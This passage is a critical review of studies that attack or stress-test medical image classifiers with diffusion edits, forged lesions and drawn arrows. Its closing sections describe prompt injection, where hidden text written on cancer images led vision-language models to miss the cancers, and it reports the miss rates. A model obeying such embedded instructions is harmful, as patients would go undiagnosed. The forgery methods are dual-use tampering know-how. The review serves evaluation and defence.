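| VQ-VAE-GAN autoencoder | 0.983 | +0.001 | 16.2% | 11% |
| Diffusion, strength 0.5 | 0.213 | −0.341 | 46.5% | 51% |

Without any attack, 11% of correctly classified images became misclassified with the second autoencoder and 51% with the diffusion model. An attack study that counted every new error as a success would report these percentages as its success rates. The autoencoder's 11% would not show up in AUROC, because about as many predictions changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

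The drop in AUROC depended on how much of the image the diffusion model regenerated. Across all lesions, the change in AUROC was near zero at a strength of 0.05 and −0.292 at 0.7. For masses, the AUROC was 0.461 at a strength of 0.5, which Bertrand and Cardei interpret as a sign that the regenerated images systematically misled the classifier. Their 95% interval for the drop would put the AUROC between 0.38 and 0.54, so the classifier may instead have been guessing at random.

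The generators received each lesion's class as an extra input, which may have helped them preserve the signs of disease. No radiologist checked the rebuilt crops, and at an SSIM of 0.213 some of the masses may have looked different. These crops also come from a mammography model, so the percentages can't be subtracted from the results of an attack on chest X-rays.

### A text-guided attack on chest X-rays

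*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with a real X-ray and the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is a made-up word with no fixed meaning. The generator encodes the X-ray, adds noise, removes it in one step guided by the prompt, and decodes the result, which the classifier then scores. The software adjusts the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers, in the direction that would have increased the classifier's error. The generator and the classifier stay frozen.

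The attacks target two kinds of classifier. One kind detects atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and an attack succeeds when the score is on the wrong side of 0.5. The other kind scores 15 labels, and an attack succeeds when every disease on the film's original label scores below its threshold, regardless of the other scores. For each film, the method keeps the successful version with the smallest squared pixel difference from the original.

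The table gives the AUROC of each network on clean films and under each attack.

| Task | Films | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Clean | 0.7931 | 0.7561 | 0.6777 |
| Atelectasis | FGSM | 0.4986 | 0.7327 | 0.6494 |
| Atelectasis | PGD | 0.4531 | 0.7451 | 0.6625 |
| Atelectasis | Carlini–Wagner | 0.4496 | 0.6894 | 0.5337 |
| Atelectasis | Text-guided | 0.3885 | 0.5646 | 0.4032 |
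| Many diseases | Clean | 0.8319 | 0.7810 | 0.7989 |
| Many diseases | FGSM | 0.5230 | 0.5164 | 0.5232 |
| Many diseases | PGD | 0.5641 | 0.5027 | 0.4959 |
| Many diseases | Carlini–Wagner | 0.5373 | 0.5380 | 0.5080 |
| Many diseases | Text-guided | 0.4878 | 0.4531 | 0.4441 |

The text-guided attack gave the lowest AUROC in all six comparisons. Its films also looked most like the originals, with an SSIM of 0.9080, against 0.8488 for Carlini–Wagner, 0.8124 for PGD and 0.5160 for FGSM. Its LPIPS was 0.1670 and its FID was 51.23, against 0.2397 and 62.58 for Carlini–Wagner (lower is better for both). A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis films and 73.8% of the many-disease films. Smoothing and JPEG compression recovered very little of the lost AUROC.

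In one example, the classifier predicted emphysema for a film labelled with fluid around the lungs. For three films labelled "No Finding", it predicted consolidation, fluid and an enlarged heart. The enlarged heart would be a good case to check more closely, since a reader can measure the heart before and after the attack.

### Weak baselines and missing controls

The comparison with the older attacks doesn't establish much. PGD lowered the ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis only from 0.7561 to 0.7451, although undefended networks usually fail almost completely under a competent PGD search. In three of the six comparisons, single-step FGSM did more harm than PGD. Pal and colleagues don't state the pixel budget or the number of steps. The low SSIM of the FGSM films suggests that FGSM, at least, had a budget large enough to damage the images visibly. The many-disease baselines look stronger, but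 a tester would still want a properly tuned search before concluding that text guidance does more damage.

The AUROC figures for atelectasis also don't fit the stated procedure. Pal and colleagues write that they kept the successful films for evaluation. By their definition of success, every kept film with atelectasis scores 0.5 or less and every kept film without it scores above 0.5. Every diseased film would then score below every healthy one, and the AUROC would be exactly 0. The reported values of 0.3885 to 0.5646 must therefore include failed attacks, or some films must have stopped fooling the classifier before the final scoring. Pal and colleagues don't report an attack success rate that would show which happened.

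The largest gap is the lack of a regeneration control. FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner alter pixels directly, so only the text-guided attack benefits from any damage the generator does. The text-guided attack's SSIM of 0.9080 lies between the 0.93 and 0.85 that Chambon and colleagues measured for an encoder and decoder alone. The film collections and image sizes may differ, but much of the visible change could plausibly come from compression.

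Regeneration probably doesn't explain the whole result. Losing evidence of disease tends to push AUROC towards 0.5, but the DenseNet and EfficientNet fell to about 0.4 on atelectasis, which looks more like the effect of a search that moved scores in the wrong direction. The ResNet's 0.5646 and the many-disease figures, which lie between 0.44 and 0.49, are harder to explain. Damage from the generator could account for a larger share of those results. The size of that share depends on the noise level, which Pal and colleagues also leave out.

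Pal and colleagues argue that the generator keeps altered films close to real radiographs, but this depends on the images used to train it. The standard Stable Diffusion model was trained on web images and their captions, and they don't describe retraining it on X-rays. The anatomy in their films comes mostly from the source film. Training on photographs gives a generator little information about which small changes in lung texture an X-ray machine or a patient could produce.

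### What the clinician's readings can support

Pal and colleagues deserve credit for asking a clinician to read the films, since many attack studies rely on similarity scores. They describe the reading as an initial assessment and call for several radiologists and a measure of agreement between them. They don't report how many films the clinician read, so the precision of the results is unclear. If the clinician read 49 atelectasis films, the smallest number that gives 95.9% after rounding, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 99%.

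The 73.8% figure appears in the abstract but not in the results. It means the clinician read 26.2% of the many-disease films differently after the attack. If the attack changed the visible signs of disease in those films, the old labels no longer apply and some of the classifier's "errors" may be correct. The clinician might also have changed some readings simply on seeing the same film twice. Mixing unaltered repeats into the reading list would show how often that happens.

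Without the repeats, the safest course is to drop the films that the clinician read differently and recalculate the AUROC. Some failures would very likely remain. The atelectasis result is the better evidence, because the clinician's reading rarely changed and two of the networks fell well below chance. It supports only the conclusion that someone with full access to a classifier can mislead it with films that one clinician mostly reads as before. Pal and colleagues did not test whether their films also mislead classifiers not used in the search.

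### Prompt2Perturb on breast ultrasound

*Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* (Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attack on breast ultrasound, uses nearly the same steps. It starts with a prompt that describes a benign tumour, a malignant tumour or no tumour, then adjusts the text encoder for up to 500 rounds per image. Each round draws fresh noise from the lowest 50 noise levels. On Stable Diffusion's usual schedule of 1,000 levels, this limits the factor that multiplies errors in the noise estimate to at most about 0.2.

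P2P was compared with FGSM, PGD and Diff-PGD, an earlier method that runs PGD inside a diffusion process. The tests used three public image collections and three small networks. Each attack started from an image that the network had classified correctly.

| Collection | Network | FGSM | PGD | Diff-PGD | P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI | DenseNet121 | 88% | 57% | 100% | 98% |
| BUSI | ResNet34 | 96% | 55% | 100% | 97% |
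| BUSI | SqueezeNet1.1 | 49% | 33% | 74% | 96% |
| BUS-BRA | DenseNet121 | 93% | 43% | 100% | 94% |
| BUS-BRA | ResNet34 | 81% | 31% | 100% | 93% |
| BUS-BRA | SqueezeNet1.1 | 69% | 43% | 75% | 74% |
| UDIAT | DenseNet121 | 97% | 17% | 100% | 86% |
| UDIAT | ResNet34 | 98% | 23% | 100% | 97% |
| UDIAT | SqueezeNet1.1 | 59% | 16% | 77% | 76% |

P2P had a higher success rate than Diff-PGD in only one of the nine comparisons, but its images looked more like the originals, with a lower LPIPS in all nine. On BUSI images attacked through ResNet34, P2P had an LPIPS of 0.12 and an FID of 43, compared with 0.31 and 117 for Diff-PGD.

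The PGD baseline is again suspect. It took 200 steps with a limit of 0.03 per pixel, about 8/255, and still did worse than single-step FGSM every time. FGSM had a larger limit, 0.05, but that shouldn't explain why PGD fooled one network only 17% of the time when FGSM fooled it 97% of the time. PGD's images also had a lower SSIM than FGSM's in all nine comparisons, even though PGD had to stay closer to the original pixels. A mistake in the attack, or in how the software averaged the scores, seems more likely than real robustness in the networks.

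Medghalchi and colleagues found that the noise level affected the success rate, as the denoising formula suggests. With only the lowest 20 levels, success on one network fell from 97% to 83%. Allowing 100 levels kept success at 97% but raised the time per image from 178 to 280 seconds. They expect changes at low noise levels to affect mainly edges and fine texture, which they compare to the effect of a different probe frequency or angle. The comparison is reasonable, but they didn't check it against images from a real probe.

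Medghalchi and colleagues also write that clinical words in the prompt ensure that the images stay clinically accurate. The study can't support this claim because no radiologist or sonographer read the images. Readers judge a breast lump partly by its edges and texture. The method includes a term that discourages departures from the original image, but it gives more than a thousand times as much weight to the term for misleading the classifier. Removing the first term only lowered the success rate from 97% to 96% and SSIM, a measure of image similarity, from 0.81 to 0.80. Yet they point to streaks in an image made without that term that may obscure fine structures. SSIM hardly reflects such streaks, so it is a poor substitute for having a radiologist or sonographer read the images.

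*Medical image classification attack based on texture manipulation* has the same problem with chest X-rays and skin images. It changes their texture using CycleGAN, a network that converts images from one style to another, on the premise that medical classification relies on texture more than photograph classification does. If this is true, changing the texture could also change the diagnosis.

P2P also needs a regeneration control because its 500 rounds give it many chances to succeed by luck. Each round uses new noise and so produces a different image. If an ordinary prompt had a 1% chance of flipping the prediction in each round, and the rounds were independent, at least one of 500 would flip it 99.3% of the time. The control must therefore get as many tries as the attack. Passing each image through the generator only once would make the attack look more effective than it is. However,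 the noise is mild, and Bertrand and Cardei saw almost no loss of AUROC at a comparable strength on mammograms, so the control might well show that the altered text causes most of the flips.

### CoRPA and the rewritten report

In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) change the report that goes with a chest X-ray and then generate a new X-ray from the changed report. They sorted MIMIC chest X-rays into six classes: healthy, cancer, pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), enlarged heart and pneumothorax. With a consultant radiologist, they grouped the phrases that indicate each class into 17 concepts, such as "nodule" or "fluid". Software removes sentences that rule a disease out, then marks each concept as present or absent in the report.

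The test uses two kinds of change to a report. The first swaps signs within one disease. For example, a report that mentions an effusion and fluid might instead mention an effusion and a meniscus sign, the curved upper edge that fluid forms against the chest wall. The second keeps the original class and adds a sign of another, such as an infection. The software deletes sentences or inserts them from other reports to match the change, then gives the new report to a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on MIMIC films.

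Rafferty and colleagues made four new films for each of 3,590 test films and tested seven networks on them. CoRPA changes concepts at random, and every network receives the same images. It doesn't query the classifier or search for its weaknesses, so although they call it a black-box attack, it has more in common with a corruption benchmark than with the other two attacks.

After a change within one disease, a network fails if its predicted label changes. When the report adds a disease, the network passes only if it gives its two highest scores to the original and added classes. Six classes form 15 pairs, only one of which is correct, so a network ranking the classes at random would fail 14 times in 15 (93.3%). The image counts in the table follow from the class sizes, and the figures for guessing assume that each label is equally likely.

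| Change to the report | Generated films | Failure by random guessing | Mean failure of the seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different signs of the same disease | 2,792 | 83.3% | 47.3% |
| Second disease added | 11,568 | 93.3% | 88.2% |
| All changes | 14,360 | 91.4% | 80.1% |

The 88.2% is therefore only slightly better than guessing. Rafferty and colleagues don't report how often the networks would fail the same rule on real films that show two diseases, which a tester needs to know. The overall 80.1% also depends on the mix of changes. Four out of five generated films have an added disease, and with equal numbers of the two kinds of change, the overall rate would be about 68%.

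Healthy reports raise another problem. Each has only one concept, so all four of its changes add a disease. The films generated from these altered reports make up 6,480 of the 11,568 in the added-disease test, or 56%. Under the rule as Rafferty and colleagues describe it, a network must rank both "healthy" and the new disease in its top two. But a film with a pneumothorax isn't healthy, and their own labelling of real films removes the healthy label whenever a report mentions a disease. A network that correctly ranked "pneumothorax" first and "healthy" last would count as fooled. They note that CoRPA affected the healthy class most, but this rule would produce that result even with a perfect classifier.

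### Did the classifier fail, or the generated film?

The generated films may not show what the reports describe. On the original films, mean AUROC ranged from 0.653 for the weakest network to 0.848 for the strongest. On the generated films, all seven networks scored between 0.524 and 0.547. If the signs of disease were still visible, the stronger networks would probably have kept some of their lead. Since every network fell to nearly the same low level, the results suggest a problem with the images or their labels, although a weakness shared by all seven networks could produce the same pattern.

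Classifiers don't fail on every generated X-ray. Chambon and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ten hand-picked films, five without findings and five with an obvious effusion. An existing classifier separated their best model's films with and without an effusion with 95% accuracy. For CoRPA, the AUROC for effusion was between 0.53 and 0.59. These results are far from directly comparable, because Chambon and colleagues used short prompts about one clearly visible finding and only 50 films per prompt.

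If a report is long, the added finding could be cut off before it affects the image. The usual text encoder for Stable Diffusion reads only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words), and CoRPA inserts the new sentence second from the end. Rafferty and colleagues remove many sentences first, which helps, but they don't say how many reports still exceeded the limit.

*Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025) had experts assess generated chest films and found a trade-off between how real the films looked and how accurately they showed the requested findings. The radiologist who worked on CoRPA helped define the concepts, but that study does not report that anyone read the 14,360 films.

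CoRPA also generates each film from noise, without constraining it to match the original patient's anatomy. The heart, ribs and lung shape can all change along with one sentence in the report, so a different prediction can't be traced to that sentence. Films generated from the unaltered reports would have helped, but Rafferty and colleagues present none.

They conclude that networks with strong resistance to ordinary attacks are much weaker against clinical changes, because the three networks with the highest failure rates under CoRPA were also the most resistant to SimBA, a standard black-box attack. However, the overall CoRPA failure rates range only from 76.1% to 82.2%, and the two attacks count failures differently. The test for changes within a disease also favours a network that rarely changes its answer. This may be why ConvNeXt-B, the weakest network on clean films, failed that test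 less often (41.9%) than the much better EfficientNetV2-S (55.3%).

CoRPA's results show that these classifiers and this generator often disagree about what a film contains, which is a warning for anyone who plans to train or test a classifier on the generated films. The results don't yet show that a clinically meaningful change causes a classifier to miss a disease visible on the film. Changing reports through a list of clinical concepts is still a method worth keeping, because a radiologist can read the list and object to a change before anyone generates an image. That isn't possible with the 59,136 numbers of a learned prompt.

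### How to separate the causes

A tester can separate the generator's effect from the effect of the text by making several versions of each film and running the same classifier on all of them.

| Version of the film | Possible causes of a new error |
|---|---|
| Encoded and decoded only | Compression |
| Noised and denoised with an ordinary prompt | Compression and the generator's guesses |
| The same, with as many tries as the attack | The causes above, plus repeated chances |
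| Attacked version | The causes above, plus the altered text |

As an invented example, suppose the classifier is right about 1,000 clean films but wrong about 40 of them in the first version, 90 in the second, 250 in the third and 800 in the fourth. The attack's success rate is 80%, but the generator would reach 25% with an ordinary prompt and the same number of tries. Film readers should view the third and fourth versions in mixed order, without knowing which is which, so that any change the generator makes to the diagnosis shows up in both groups.

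For a test like CoRPA, the control is an image generated from the unaltered report, using the same starting noise as the image generated from the altered report. Sharing the noise makes the two images more alike, but changing a sentence in the report can still shift the anatomy. The editing tool RadEdit regenerates only a marked part of a real image, which keeps the rest of the patient's anatomy in place.

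Even with these controls, a classifier's performance on generated images might not predict its performance on real ones. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tests this with generated changes that aren't attacks. Its generator changes the type of scanner or the patient's recorded sex in chest X-rays and mammograms while largely preserving the anatomy. The researchers compared how three network designs performed on the generated images and on real images from the changed setting. The generated images were better than ordinary image distortions for predicting the direction and relative size of the performance changes and for ranking the models.

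That kind of check is possible for a new scanner, because a hospital can collect real films from it. The check is much harder for films altered by an optimised prompt, because there may be no real films with the same change.

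## Testing edits to lesions, devices and markers

A local edit changes one thing, such as a lesion, a chest drain or a printed letter, and leaves most of the image unchanged. If the prediction changes, the reason is easier to identify than when a generator has redrawn the whole image. But the tester has to decide beforehand whether the edit changes the correct answer.

### Edits that should and shouldn't change the answer

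If a tester erases the chest drain from a film that shows a pneumothorax, the classifier's pneumothorax score should stay about the same. This is an invariance test, and the classifier fails if its answer changes. Erasing the pneumothorax but leaving the drain is a sensitivity test. The correct answer is now different, so the score should fall, and a classifier that keeps its original answer fails the test.

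In a norm-bounded attack, every altered image is scored against the clean image's label y, so the attack can only find failures of invariance. Testing sensitivity requires giving the edited image a new label y′ and measuring L(f(T(x)), y′).

Norm-bounded tests can even favour a classifier that ignores the lungs, such as one that reports a pneumothorax whenever it detects a chest drain. If the drain is 0.3 brighter than the lung behind it, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can darken the drain and brighten the lung by 0.031 each, which removes only a fifth of the contrast. The drain stays visible, so the classifier can give the same answer and appear robust.

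The drain in this example is a shortcut. Doctors insert drains to treat pneumothorax, so the two appear together in most training films, but the drain doesn't show whether the lung is still collapsed. Ordinary test accuracy often doesn't reveal a shortcut because the test films contain the same pairing. Only 1% of the films in CANDID-PTX, a public collection of chest films, show a drain without a pneumothorax, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose one percentage point of accuracy.

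### How RadEdit changes part of a film

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) built RadEdit, an editing tool that produces images with combinations of features that real collections lack. A text prompt alone was not enough, because their image generator had learned the same pairings from its training images. When they used LANCE, an earlier prompt-only method, to remove a pneumothorax, the drain disappeared too.

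Their generator is a diffusion model of the same general type as Stable Diffusion, trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. RadEdit first inverts the film, which means that it works out what the generator would need in order to redraw that exact film. It makes a series of increasingly noisy copies of the film's compressed code. Then, at each noise level t, the network predicts the next cleaner copy, and the tool records how far the prediction misses:

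zₜ = (x̂ₜ₋₁ − μ̂ₜ) / σₜ

Here x̂ₜ₋₁ is the cleaner copy, μ̂ₜ is the prediction and σₜ is the amount of noise the generator adds at that level. If the generator starts from the noisiest copy and adds back each recorded miss, it recovers the original code. RadEdit repeats this process but changes the network's estimate of the noise in one region.

A mask called the edit mask marks that region. To remove a disease, Pérez-García and colleagues used the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a stock phrase for a normal film. The network estimates the noise once without the prompt (n₀) and once with it (n₁), and the tool exaggerates the difference:

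n̂ = n₀ + 15 · (n₁ − n₀)

If the two estimates are 0.20 and 0.21, the result is 0.35. Amplifying the difference this much helps remove the disease completely but could distort the rest of the film, so the tool uses n̂ only inside the edit mask and n₀ everywhere else.

A second mask, the keep mask, protects a region such as the drain. After every step, the tool replaces the generator's output there with the copy it saved during the inversion. Areas outside both masks follow the estimate made without the prompt, so they can adjust slightly and blend with the edit. Otherwise, the edit can leave a visible seam around the mask.

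The masks act on the compressed code, so decoding can still blur fine detail in a protected drain. The tool also uses a separate model to compare the change in the image with the change in its description, and discards edits where the two match poorly. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that this model may have its own biases and doesn't detect the artefacts that earlier editing methods produce.

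To check whether the edits moved the anatomy, they also edited fluid into films of healthy lungs, had a network outline the lungs, and measured the overlap with the original outlines, where 100 is a perfect match. The overlap was 95.5 on the original films, 93.9 after RadEdit and 80.1 after LANCE with the same inversion method.

### A COVID-19 classifier that recognised the source

The first experiment follows work by DeGrave and colleagues, who found that COVID-19 detectors relied on differences between hospitals. Pérez-García and colleagues trained a "weak" classifier on COVID-19 films from one collection, BIMCV, and negative films from another, MIMIC, so it could do well by recognising a film's source from its printed markers or framing. They trained a "strong" classifier on positive and negative films from BIMCV alone.

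They then used RadEdit to remove the signs of COVID-19 from BIMCV films. Boxes around those signs served as the edit mask, and the keep mask covered everything else, including the markers. This produced 2,774 negative films that still looked like BIMCV films. The table shows the accuracy of these classifiers and of the pair in the second experiment, each with its standard deviation over five runs.

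| Classifier | Training films | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Accuracy on edited films |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, weak | Positives and negatives from different collections | 99.1% ± 0.2 | 5.5% ± 2.1 |
| COVID-19, strong | Both from BIMCV | 74.4% ± 3.0 | 76.0% ± 7.7 |
| Pneumothorax, weak | CANDID-PTX | 93.3% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 3.7 |
| Pneumothorax, strong | SIIM-ACR, another collection | 93.7% ± 1.3 | 81.7% ± 7.1 |

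The weak classifier still reported COVID-19 on 94.5% of the edited films. It had beaten the strong classifier by 25 percentage points on the ordinary test, so a hospital choosing between them by test accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

Damage from the generator is less likely to explain this failure than it was in the text-guided attacks, because the weak classifier kept its answer when it should have changed it. The more serious risk is that the edit left some of the disease in the film, so "COVID-19" would still be correct. This may explain some of the 24% of edited films that the strong classifier called positive, but it is unlikely to explain the weak classifier's 94.5%.

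The strong classifier's two scores are close, which Pérez-García and colleagues take as a sign of good edits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every edited film is negative, so a program that never reported COVID-19 would score 100% on them. The experiment also doesn't show which clue the weak classifier used. A tester could find out by editing markers, framing and contrast one at a time.

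### The drain that stays after the pneumothorax has gone

In the second experiment, Pérez-García and colleagues took films from CANDID-PTX that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain. They edited out the pneumothorax and protected the drain with the keep mask. Real films show a drain without a pneumothorax when the lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place. Doctors take a film at that stage to see whether the treatment has worked, and a classifier that responds to the drain would wrongly report that the pneumothorax is still there.

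The weak classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 17.9% on the 628 edited films. This agrees with an earlier study of real films by Rueckel and colleagues, who found that pneumothorax classifiers did much worse when a film showed a drain but no pneumothorax.

The ordinary test set had only 16 real films of this kind. If a classifier got three of the 16 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 4% to 46%. Several hundred edited films give a much narrower interval, although it accounts only for sampling error, not for flaws in the editing.

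The strong classifier, which had also learned to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain, kept most of its accuracy. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute its 12-point drop to a mild dependence on drains, but imperfect edits could also explain part of it. The two classifiers were trained on different films as well as different tasks, so the comparison can't show whether learning to outline caused the difference in their results.

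The opposite edit, removing the drain and keeping the pneumothorax, would test for a more dangerous error. A patient with a new pneumothorax doesn't have a drain yet, so a classifier that relies on drains may miss the person who most needs one. The tester would put the drain in the edit mask and the pneumothorax in the keep mask. If the drain crosses the pneumothorax, the masks overlap and the keep mask preserves parts of the drain. RadEdit works best when the disease and the shortcut are in different places, and Pérez-García and colleagues assume that they mostly are.

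### Forged cancers in mammograms

Security researchers make similar edits but score the results in the opposite way. In the RadEdit experiments, a classifier passes if it changes its answer after an edit removes the disease from the image. In a tampering study, that change counts as a successful attack because the patient still has the disease.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained two generative networks on mammograms. One added signs of cancer to negative images, and the other removed them from images of breasts with biopsy-proven cancer. Their classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 on 438 real test images. The table includes only the images that the classifier classified correctly before the edit.

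| Edit | Read correctly before the edit | Changed answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 of 74 | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| Cancer inserted | 319 of 364 | 209 of 319 (65.5%) |
| Both | 363 of 438 | 251 of 363 (69.1%) |

The classifier flagged 59.5% of the real cancers in the test set and 65.5% of the inserted ones, so it seems to have responded to forged cancers much as it did to real ones. Zhou and colleagues also calculated its AUROC on the edited images, using the diagnosis that each edit was meant to show as the correct answer. It was 0.94, higher than on real mammograms. One possible reason is that the forged signs were more typical than real ones. Another is that the network that judged the forgeries during training had almost the same design as the classifier.

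Zhou and colleagues then asked five breast-imaging readers to tell real mammograms from edited ones. Between two rounds of reading, they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its edited version and the difference between them.

| Reader (years of experience) | Edited images identified, before training | Edited images identified, after training | Real images identified, before training | Real images identified, after training |
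|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The readers identified between 29% and 71% of the edited images before training and between 27% and 70% after it. The average rose only from 46% to 49%. Zhou and colleagues write that training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no downside, but the figures support this only for Reader 3. Reader 2 caught 14 percentage points more of the edited images but recognised 16 points fewer of the real ones, so this reader seems to have become more suspicious rather than better at telling them apart.

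The readers could answer "not a real mammogram", so they knew to look for forgeries, and about half the images were edited. Radiologists in a clinic would have less reason to suspect an image, though they could compare it with the patient's earlier mammograms. The readers also gave no diagnoses, so the study doesn't show how often the edits would have misled them about cancer.

### Lung nodules added to and removed from CT scans

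*CT-GAN* (Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) used generative networks to insert or remove lung nodules, the small round growths that may be early cancers. The networks redrew a small block of each scan to fit the anatomy around it. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that any had been altered. A program that had won a $1 million competition for detecting lung cancer analyzed the same scans.

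The edits added nodules to the scans of 30 of the 80 patients and removed real nodules from the scans of another 30. The remaining 20 patients had unaltered scans. The table gives the number of patients for whom each reader reached the false diagnosis.

| Reader | Cancer reported after insertion | Cancer missed after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist 2 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
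| Radiologist 3 | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Program | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

On the unaltered scans, the radiologists missed one cancer between them and raised no false alarms. Mirsky and colleagues put the average success rate at 99.2% for insertion and 95.8% for removal. The insertion figure matches the table, but the removal figure is too high, since their counts give 89% by patient and about 95% by nodule.

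After learning about the tampering, the radiologists read another 20 scans. Insertion now succeeded 70% of the time and removal 90%. One radiologist had noticed a pattern that revealed several inserted nodules. Removal leaves less to notice, because the reader has to suspect an ordinary-looking piece of lung. All these percentages come from three readers and a small number of scans, so small differences between them mean little.

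Cruder forgeries did not work as well. Mirsky and colleagues also pasted real nodules into ten healthy scans without fitting them to the anatomy, and one radiologist identified all ten as fakes. The pasted nodules cut across airways, and their noise didn't match the surrounding noise. The same radiologist also called three of ten genuine scans fake, so some of this success came from a tendency to suspect any scan.

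### Misled about the patient, right about the image

The CT program and the radiologists reported nearly all of the inserted nodules. These reports were wrong about the patients but may have been correct readings of the scans, which did show convincing nodules. Likewise, when an edit has removed every sign of a cancer, a report of no cancer is wrong about the patient but may be a correct reading of the scan.

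If a tester counts it as an error when a classifier detects an inserted cancer, a worse classifier can look safer. A program that called every mammogram negative would make no such errors. In the mammogram study, the classifier called 110 of the 319 images with an inserted cancer negative. Some of those forgeries may have been unconvincing, but the classifier may also have missed cancers that were plain to see.

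The tester should ask readers what the edited image shows before scoring the classifier. If they see a nodule and the classifier reports one, the classifier has passed a sensitivity test, but the hospital has a file security problem. To address that problem, Mirsky and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which would work much like the stored hashes that Finlayson and colleagues proposed. If readers agree that the cancer is still visible but the classifier no longer reports it, the classifier has failed.

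### Patches and markers

A visible patch is a small area where an attacker can set pixels to any value, like a sticker on the film. On a 224 by 224 image, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.8% of the area. Zhou and colleagues chose not to study such patches because they are often obvious to a viewer, but they didn't measure how often people notice them. The argument also fails when software sorts films before anyone looks at them.

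In a patch test, the tester has to keep the patch away from the disease. Otherwise the classifier may miss a nodule simply because the patch hides it. A plain grey patch of the same size in the same place is a good control because it shows how much harm comes from covering that part of the film.

Radiographers mark the patient's left or right side on ordinary X-ray films with a letter, and the style of the letter often differs between hospitals. *Dyslexify* (2025) compares two models that link images with text and finds that the X-ray model responds more strongly to words inside an image than the skin-lesion model does. The suggested reason is that letters such as "R" are common in X-ray training data, but the study didn't test this by training a model on films without letters.

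A tester can replace one hospital's "R" marker with another hospital's "R" and expect the same diagnosis. Replacing it with an "L" can change the correct diagnosis, because readers use the letter to identify the affected lung and to help distinguish a heart on the right side of the chest from a flipped film. But a classifier that reports only whether pneumonia is present should give the same answer with either letter.

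Other objects can reveal the diagnosis, as a drain does. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of questions about medical images, lists splints and casts, which show where an injury is, and arrows, circles and coloured overlays that point to the answer. It recommends removing drawn marks and testing again, and dropping the question if removing them makes the image hard to interpret. The same advice would suit a classifier's test set, because radiologists sometimes save films with their own arrows drawn on.

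### Arrows on films

Drawn marks matter more for vision-language models, which read a question about an image and write an answer. *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025) reports that marks meant to help such a model sometimes misled it about whether an abnormality was present. In another case, the model may have counted the marks on a scan instead of the kidneys.

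*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested how arrows on chest films affect ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model chose one of 12 labels for each film. The researchers then added an arrow to the films that the model had labelled correctly and asked again. An arrow pointing away from the finding changed an average of 61.7% of the correct answers, and even an arrow pointing at the finding, which should have helped, changed 42.4%.

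Only 16.5% of the new errors caused by the misplaced arrows matched the finding that the arrow was supposed to suggest. False text was more likely to produce the error it suggested. When Lee and colleagues supplied a misleading preliminary note beside the film, 78.1% of the correct answers changed, and 85.3% of those changes were to the finding in the note.

The arrow figures probably overstate the effect, because the models were poor at the task even without an arrow. Their accuracy then ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%, and guessing among 12 labels gives 8.3%. The weakest model's 20 correct answers may all have been lucky guesses, which almost any change to an image can undo. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They ran each test only once and used fewer films in the arrow tests than in the rest of the study.

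### Text written on images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, added hidden instructions to ignore a cancer. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers. Nine were CT, MRI or ultrasound images of the liver, and the rest were skin photographs, endoscopy images and microscope slides.

| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
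|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These rates combine instructions written on the image with instructions in the accompanying text or on a preceding image, so they don't isolate the effect of words on a scan. Faint or tiny writing worked about as well as large, clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint writing had less effect on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of cancers with faint writing, fewer than with no instruction, which shows how unreliable percentages from 18 images can be.

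All four models date from 2024, and their makers have since released newer ones. The study still shows a kind of failure that exposure and rotation tests can't reveal. A vision-language model may follow words on a scan as instructions, which an ordinary classifier can't do.

A model can also fail because the writing covers or distracts from the disease, so a tester needs to separate the effect of the words' meaning from the effect of their presence. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, did this with skin photographs and a system that looks up similar cases before it answers. Misleading diagnostic text shifted the encoder's representation of the photograph towards the meaning of the text, scoring 0.37 on their measure. Neutral text with the same size, position, contrast and number of characters scored 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A shape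 of equal size and brightness that doesn't point at anything would be a similar control for the arrow experiment.

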